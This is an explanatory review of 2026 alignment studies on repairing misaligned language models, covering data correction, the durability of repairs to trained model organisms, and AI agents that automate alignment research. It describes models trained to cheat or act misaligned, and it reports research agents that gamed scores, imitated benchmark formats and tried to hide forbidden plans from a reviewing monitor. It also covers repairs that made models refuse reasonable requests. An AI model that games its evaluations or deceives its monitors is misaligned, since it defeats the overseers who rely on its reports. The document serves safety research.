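A developer who finds harmful examples before training will probably want to delete them. Epifano compared deletion with correction, using 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary conversations. A fixed random selection of the bad examples was either deleted or given new answers, and everything else stayed the same. A language model wrote the new answers, with instructions to keep them medically correct and close to the original length. Qwen2.5-14B was trained three times for each set-up.

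| Share of bad examples treated | Misaligned answers after deletion (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

The advantage of correction at 25 percent is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 13.2. The interval is wide because, with only three pairs of runs, it has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average. At 10 percent, the difference could be due to chance. Correction also improved the answers to new medical questions much more than deletion did.

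Part of the gap may come from how the experiment kept the amount of training equal. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples shortens the dataset, so the model sees the remaining ones about 1.14 times each. It therefore sees only 14 percent fewer bad answers in total, whereas correction removes 25 percent. One of the controls suggests that this difference matters little. It restored the dataset to its full length by replacing the deleted examples with the same number of human-written answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets. The misalignment rate was 26.3 percent, about the same as after deletion alone.

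Other controls tested which part of the correction mattered. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice gave a rate of 29.6 percent, no better than leaving them alone. Correct answers that came with the original dataset worked about as well as the new ones (25.1 and 24.8 percent). These results suggest that the correct content caused the improvement, although three runs are too few to rule out small differences.

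Some of the correct answers can be to different questions from the bad examples. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1 percent, roughly halfway between the results for deletion and correction. Model-written answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets also helped, giving 21.8 percent. Asking the model that wrote them to act as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant lowered that figure by less than one point, which Epifano counts as equivalent.

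Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on Gemma-4-12B and by 14.9 points on Qwen trained with risky financial advice. In a further test, training on examples of cheating on tasks raised a cheating score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100 but caused hardly any broad misalignment. Deleting a quarter of the cheating examples did not change the score, while replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21 points.

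The same corrections can repair a model that has already learned from the bad data. Epifano gave the misaligned Qwen models 107 more training steps, and the misalignment rate fell to 2.4 percent with corrected answers to the original questions and 2.5 percent with correct answers to other medical questions. Training on ordinary chat with answers of similar length reduced it to 14.9 percent, so nearly half the original misalignment disappeared without medical corrections. The repaired models' medical answers were still more than ten points worse than the original Qwen's on a 100-point scale, and nobody tested whether the repair would survive further training.

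### Three measures of a repair

He and colleagues tested that question by measuring how much of a behaviour a repair removes immediately, how much of it returns after further training, and how much general ability the model keeps. They applied these measures to two kinds of model organism. The first misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular kind of cue. The second is the GPT-OSS-20B model trained on insecure code, which misbehaves without a specific trigger.

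The organism with the cue cheats on multiple-choice questions. The researchers added hints to the questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given E as the answer, and trained the model to follow them to a wrong option. Of the questions that the GPT-OSS-20B organism could answer correctly without a hint, it switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3 percent. The rate for the original model was 26.1 percent.

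They compared fine-tuning on correct answers with gradient ascent, which makes the bad examples less probable, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for all responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and responses with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, then $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma \approx 0.87$, so $A_i$ is about 0.58 for each good response and −1.73 for the bad one. If all four responses are good, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A partly repaired model seldom misbehaves from a fresh start, so it gets little training in recovering from misbehaviour.

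The researchers' own method, PEARL, is meant to provide that practice. Before the repair, they save bad answers from the organism. During training, the model answers some prompts normally, and for others it continues a saved bad answer that was cut off at a random point. Only the text the model adds earns a reward, so it learns to recover from a bad beginning. A simpler method, Prefix-SFT, uses the same beginnings but fine-tunes the model on a fixed correction. None of these methods uses the model's activations.

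The table gives results, in percent, for the cheating GPT-OSS-20B. The last two columns show how often the hints worked after training on 2,000 more cheating examples, or on 6,000 hint-free examples of reasoning about maths and code.

| Repair | Correct without hints | Hint followed | After cheating examples | After reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.9 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
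| Prefix-SFT | 56.8 | 8.4 | 35.4 | not reported |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 6.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

PEARL gave the best result on every measure, but the cheating returned in all four models when they were given enough examples of it. Harmless reasoning examples roughly doubled the cheating rate for each of the three repairs tested with them.

The results for the smaller Qwen3-4B show why ability has to be measured as well. After gradient ascent, the model followed only 0.6 percent of hints, the lowest rate of all, but it answered fewer than 1 percent of the hinted questions correctly. GRPO alone made the model much worse at answering questions and did not reduce the cheating. The repair from plain fine-tuning held up better than PEARL's against 2,000 new cheating examples, perhaps because the correct answers targeted the cue so directly.

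No such targeted examples exist for the model trained on insecure code. He and colleagues used 500 general safety questions with good answers instead, and rewarded the model according to GPT-4o-mini's rating of how well each response matched human values. They then trained the repaired models on the insecure code again. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Repair | At once | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 |
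|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after brief fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Prefix-SFT and PEARL give similar results at first but very different ones after 18,000 examples, so how well a repair initially removes misbehaviour is a poor guide to how long it will last. The pattern was similar on 48 other questions, where Prefix-SFT started slightly better than PEARL (1.2 percent against 1.6) but ended much worse (12.5 against 2.0). The secure-code repair, which had worked very well on GPT-4o, gave little lasting protection.

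The comparison understates how well ordinary reinforcement learning works. GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of fine-tuning, but they did better on this organism without it. In single runs without that step, and with the same number of responses per prompt, GRPO ended at 1.5 percent after 18,000 examples and PEARL at 0.1 percent. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning therefore seems to come from rewarding the model's own good answers, with a smaller amount from the bad beginnings.

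GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so PEARL could have produced answers that only that grader would rate well. Three other models also graded the answers and rated at most 1.4 percent of them misaligned at any stage. PEARL modestly lowered accuracy on an unrelated set of 200 multiple-choice questions, from 55.2 to 53.3 percent, but the drop was almost six points when the questions contained misleading hints.

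In all these tests, the researchers chose the further training data in advance. Attackers kept beating KataGo after it was repaired, which suggests that data selected to undo a particular repair might work much faster.

### When later training is harmless

Developers are more likely to continue training a model on harmless data than on 18,000 pieces of insecure code. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) examined how training on harmless data affects good behaviour. Other researchers had trained Qwen3-32B to answer in the spirit of a philosophical text about impermanence, which made it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. They tested it in staged scenarios where it could commit murder or secretly transfer data out of a system. Before that training, the model did these things in over 40 percent of cases.

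The researchers then trained the improved model on its own answers to general prompts and measured how much of the improvement it lost:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{trained}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{trained}}}$$

Here $m$ is the rate of misbehaviour. If it starts at 43 percent, falls to 10 percent and later returns to 39 percent, the share of the improvement lost is 29/33, or 88 percent. A model trained only on example answers lost that share at its worst point. A version first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy lost 39 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but both losses are large.

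The order of training also matters. Training on the philosophical answers lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, from about 70 to 48 percent. When harmless answers by the original Qwen were included from the start, the model scored 69 percent and misbehaviour stayed at 4 percent. Adding them afterwards also restored the score, but misbehaviour rose to 41 percent, as high as in the original model. The two results come from separate sets of runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

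Harmless training had the opposite effect on misbehaviour in the insecure-code organism. After the organism was repaired by fine-tuning, training on 6,000 reasoning examples lowered its misalignment rate further, from 3.6 to 0.9 percent. This may be because harmless training tends to move a model back towards its original behaviour. The original GPT-OSS-20B was rarely misaligned but often followed misleading hints, so moving back towards that behaviour would reduce misalignment but weaken the repair for cheating. This would also explain why training on ordinary chat halved the misalignment in Epifano's models, and why Qwen lost what it had learned about impermanence. The explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, since its repaired versions followed only 4 or 5 percent of hints after the reasoning examples, compared with about 20 percent for the original. If the explanation is broadly right, a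 repair that makes a model better than it was before the flaw appeared will need more protection than one that only restores its earlier behaviour.

### Using the direction or changing the data

So far, knowing the direction for misalignment has not led to a better repair than changing the data or the rewards. Steering away from the toxic persona works, but it doesn't change the weights, so the misbehaviour returns when the steering stops. The most durable repair in these studies, PEARL, uses only the model's answers and a judge's ratings. The comparison with white-box methods is inconclusive, because nobody tested steering or ablation on the same three measures. Soligo and colleagues' direction worked across several models, so it is a reasonable candidate for such a test.

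Looking inside the model did not help Epifano choose which examples to correct either. One method used the model's gradients to estimate how much each example contributed to the misalignment, and took about 12 hours on a high-end processor. Correcting the 685 examples it ranked highest gave a rate of 25.1 percent, no better than correcting 685 randomly chosen bad examples. For a few dollars, a language model read the answers and picked the most harmful ones, and correcting those brought the rate down to 22.3 percent.

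The internal findings have been more useful for detecting the problem. A developer who saw the toxic persona feature rise when 5 percent of the data were bad could stop and correct the examples before the model gave any misaligned answers to the usual questions. The developer would need an autoencoder for the model and some idea of which features to watch. OpenAI's researchers identified the toxic persona feature only after they had openly misaligned models.

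## Automated researchers correcting ten documented failures

Researchers can change a model's training data and rewards in many ways, and in most of the work so far people had to think of each change and test it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measured. They had to improve the models' scores, but did not have to explain why the models misbehaved.

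The work came out of Anthropic's fellows programme. In an earlier project there, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a different problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

### From a survey to a score

For each failure, four agents first searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing described the failure, named the benchmarks and gave the model's current scores, but contained no test questions.

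In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper proposing a method. The system locked this paper before training so the agent could not adjust its reasoning to suit the result. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, or training data that came from the agent itself or a larger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper. If the method was approved, the model was trained with it for up to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

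The agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. If $s_b$ is the trained model's result on benchmark $b$ and $s_b^0$ is the original model's, the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes is

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

The total is the geometric mean of these shares over the $n$ benchmarks, or zero if any share is zero or negative:

$$S = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

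Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 0.5 to 0.9 and another from 0.6 to 0.9, but leaves a third at 0.2. Its shares of the possible improvement are 0.8, 0.75 and 0. An ordinary average would be 0.52, but the geometric mean is 0 because one factor is 0. An agent therefore cannot succeed by fixing only the easy benchmarks. If the third benchmark rises to 0.28, its share is 0.1 and the total becomes $(0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.39$. A weakness of the score is that, if the third benchmark has 200 questions, only 16 more correct answers raise the total from 0 to 0.39.

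The table shows the best method for each failure that also passed a check on general ability.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96 |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79 |
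| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | Phi-4-mini | 57 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40 |
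| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26 |

### Two winning methods

The winning method for correcting deception trained Gemma to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The program saved the model's answers to simple questions. It then added pressure to the questions, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wanted to hear, and trained the model to repeat its original answers.

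A model trained only on such examples might learn to ignore anything added to a question, including a reasonable request for a certain format. To guard against this, the agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one included a false statement, such as the wrong capital for a country, and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. The agent also included formatting instructions that the model had to obey. The set had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and Gemma wrote every answer, apart from short fixed phrases and changes in format.

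This method trained only the attention weights, which move information between words, because the agent wanted to preserve the factual knowledge that earlier research had located in the feed-forward layers. The method did not read any activations.

The winning method for sycophancy did use the model's activations. It made a "teacher" by steering a copy of Qwen away from a direction that went with sycophancy, then trained the model to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A common measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is the KL divergence:

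$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

If the model assigns probability 0.8 to a word that agrees with the user and 0.2 to one that disagrees, and the teacher assigns the reverse, the divergence is $0.8 \ln 4 + 0.2 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.83$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The trained model keeps what it learned from the teacher, so it needs no steering afterwards.

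Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a way to correct sycophancy, this time allowing fewer kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning closed 6.0 percent of the gap with public data and 4.5 percent when the agents could also construct their own data. The figure rose to 18.7 percent when the agents could also train the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4 percent when they could use any method, including steering. Much of the difference came from the sycophancy benchmark ELEPHANT, where ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 1.5 percent of the gap and the winning method from the unrestricted search closed 33.3 percent.

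These results give some support to white-box methods, since the agents chose to use steering in 74 percent of their unrestricted attempts on sycophancy. But each figure comes from a single search on one small model, and the last step allowed techniques other than steering. Across all ten failures, 24 percent of the proposed methods steered or edited activations. Many attempts on jailbreaks combined fine-tuning with changes to a direction linked to refusal. Unlike the work on hallucination, which used probes as rewards, these attempts mostly used activations to help produce better answers for the model to learn from.

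### Benchmarks the agents never saw

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, chosen to measure the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for hallucination used a different dataset. The one for prompt injection had the model use software tools, and the one for power seeking used unseen games from a collection the agents were already targeting.

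For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. To test whether this depended on targeting several benchmarks at once, the researchers had a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks used in the main search, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made things worse by 11.9 percent on the other. It still closed 69.4 percent of the gap on the hidden benchmark.

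So a repair that failed two of three unfamiliar tests would have passed a check that used only the third. The winning methods in the main study are less likely to be this narrow, because they had to improve every scored benchmark. Still, success on one hidden benchmark is limited evidence that a behaviour has changed in general. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each aimed at one benchmark, and their winning methods showed almost no average improvement on the others. Many of the methods rejected there had raised their scores by making the model refuse harmless requests.

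The researchers also used Petri, an open auditing tool in which a language model generates scenarios meant to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. A judge then grades the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The trained models did better than the originals for nearly every failure and conversation length.

The size of the improvement varied widely. For prompt injection, the average grade in three-turn audits fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 percent of the distance to a grade of 1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the distance, although the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales are not equivalent, but the difference is too large to treat the benchmark score as an estimate of how honest the model had become. The middle-ranked deception method also did about as well in the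 audit as the top-ranked one, so the second half of the search may have improved little beyond the benchmark score.

Another run on sycophancy had a similar outcome. The researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged unusual. The best one closed 34 percent of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23 percent for the usual search over a similar number of attempts, but in the audit the model trained with it did barely better than the untrained model.

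Unlike the attackers of KataGo, the Petri auditor does not train against the repaired model, and the paper reports no adaptive test of that kind.

### Larger models and a version of Claude

The models in the main study had between 2 and 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues reran each selected training method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement on the hidden benchmarks remained. The larger model sometimes belonged to a different family, which makes it less likely that a method worked only because of a peculiarity of the original model.

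They also had agents work for a week on each of two much larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. These agents had to reduce ten kinds of harm together, from deception to emotional reliance, as scored by Petri. The average score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the first model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the second. Reducing one kind of harm seldom increased another by much, but it did conflict with helpfulness. On GLM, the best-scoring attempt closed more than twice as much of the gap as the eventual winner, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse reasonable requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved such refusals.

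The test closest to commercial practice used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some training on good behaviour but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The agents were based on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, and could change only the training data. In about 60 hours they tried more than 50 datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

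In its summary of the work, Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage. They targeted ten failures and the same audit that measured their success, whereas the production procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. The figure also counts only the examples in the winning dataset, not the search that found it. The result shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can greatly improve a large model's audit score. It is much weaker evidence that the two versions of Claude would behave equally well in use, and Chen and colleagues say that the result does not apply to alignment overall.

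### Losses that the ability check allowed

Chen and colleagues checked general ability with 300 questions from MMLU (broad knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). They rejected a method only if, on at least one of these tests, the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

With so few questions, the intervals are wide. A model that gets 70 percent of 200 questions right has an interval of about 6 points in each direction. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so its accuracy can fall by more than 10 points before the two intervals no longer overlap. The winning methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The method against reward hacking also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points.

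The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. Yet its abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability". Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), changes this to "largely preserving", which is closer to the evidence, though a ten-point loss would still matter to many users. None of the three tests covers programming, long conversations or languages other than English, so losses in those areas could have gone unnoticed.

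The researchers also did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Harmless later training had partly undone several repairs of other language models, so whether these repairs last is one of the most important open questions about them.

### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours per proposal. Chen's team implemented the proposals and tested them in the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

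That average is less informative than it sounds because, for three failures, no human proposal passed the ability check with a score above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. The best qualifying human proposals closed 51 percent of the gap for deception, 12 percent for sycophancy, 10 percent for jailbreaks and 2 percent for prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, mainly because people could submit an idea but not see its result and improve it. The agents could make about 150 attempts per failure. The chance to revise matters a lot when one weak benchmark or a failed ability check reduces the score to zero. One deception proposal would have scored 68 percent if it had passed the ability check, and its author might have fixed the problem on a second attempt. Chen and colleagues add that researchers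 at leading AI companies might have had better ideas and more reason to work hard on them.

The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. That could explain much of a small lead, but not the large leads on jailbreaks and prompt injection. On deception, Anthropic's summary makes the gap look larger by comparing 85 percent for the agents with 20 percent for people. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals.

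The agents and the humans sometimes had similar ideas. For deception, the best human proposal and the agent's method both trained the model to repeat its own plain answer under pressure. The human focused on questions where the model had given in, and the agent added the pairs of true and false statements. The agents' main advantage may therefore have been the chance to try variations.

The automated researchers are also cheaper. At the paper's rates of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding graphics processors, while a person's proposal that takes the full eight hours costs $1,200.

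In a further experiment, 30 runs started from a human proposal and 30 others chose their own starting point. Both groups reached similar scores. The paper points out that this does not make human ideas unnecessary, because all the agents began by reading human research. They also relied heavily on it. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed a published approach of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

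### Attempts to cheat

After the runs, language models read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a winning method.

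This is reassuring about the published results if the monitor found most of the cheating. Anthropic thinks it did, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Claude models also did the research, checked the code and graded the audits, so they could all miss the same problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems with shared weights and training may make correlated mistakes. It adds that after optimising for approval, the remaining errors are concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

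Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer than most because benchmarks rather than human opinions decide which method wins. That removes one source of error, but the benchmarks may not measure the right thing, and the deception audit is a reason to doubt that they do. People may also struggle to check the work afterwards. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, which often left readers with wrong impressions. The locked papers in Chen and colleagues' system should make checking easier, although people still have to read them.

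### Starting from one reported failure

The agents could work on these ten failures only because benchmarks for them already existed. New or rare failures usually have no benchmark. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated alignment agent of the same name that starts instead from a single example of bad behaviour, such as one found in an audit.

A3 first forms a hypothesis about what in the example caused the failure. It then writes new hypotheses by making one or two changes to the topic or structure of an old one. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 queries that should provoke the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones, and measures how the model responds. The results guide the next set of hypotheses. In the experiments, ten rounds produced 50 to 60 hypotheses and more than 2,000 queries.

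A3 sets aside about a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to differ from the rest, to test whether the repair generalises. A second agent fine-tunes the model on the others, mixed with the model's own answers to ordinary prompts. After each attempt, the agent adjusts the training settings and the weight given to each kind of example. It aims for a failure rate below 5 percent, a loss of no more than 1 percent on ability tests, and as few needless refusals or corrections as possible. A3 does not use the model's activations at any stage.

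Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks, mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B. On the sycophancy queries A3 had set aside, the repaired model failed 5.3 percent of the time, just above the target, and was wrongly defensive on 1.1 percent of the harmless ones. Results were weaker on established benchmarks, where the sycophancy rate fell from 68 to 42 percent and the political neutrality score rose from 45.7 to 70.4 percent. By the closed-gap formula, these are improvements of 38 and 45 percent. Scores on two difficult knowledge tests hardly changed.

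The gap between 5.3 and 42 percent probably arises because A3 wrote both its training queries and its own test. Even test queries based on unfamiliar hypotheses may share the training queries' style, which an outside benchmark does not. The same could happen with a new failure, and there would be no outside benchmark to reveal it.

A3 was much less successful on Llama-3.1-8B, which quickly lost other abilities during training. To prevent this, the agent used ordinary data for 85 percent of the training, and the sycophancy rate fell by only a little over 2 points. The settings chosen manually for Qwen did far more harm, cutting Llama's score on one knowledge test from 46 to 12 percent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to let an agent choose the settings for each model. They also recommend mixing the safety examples into a model's general training instead of adding them afterward.
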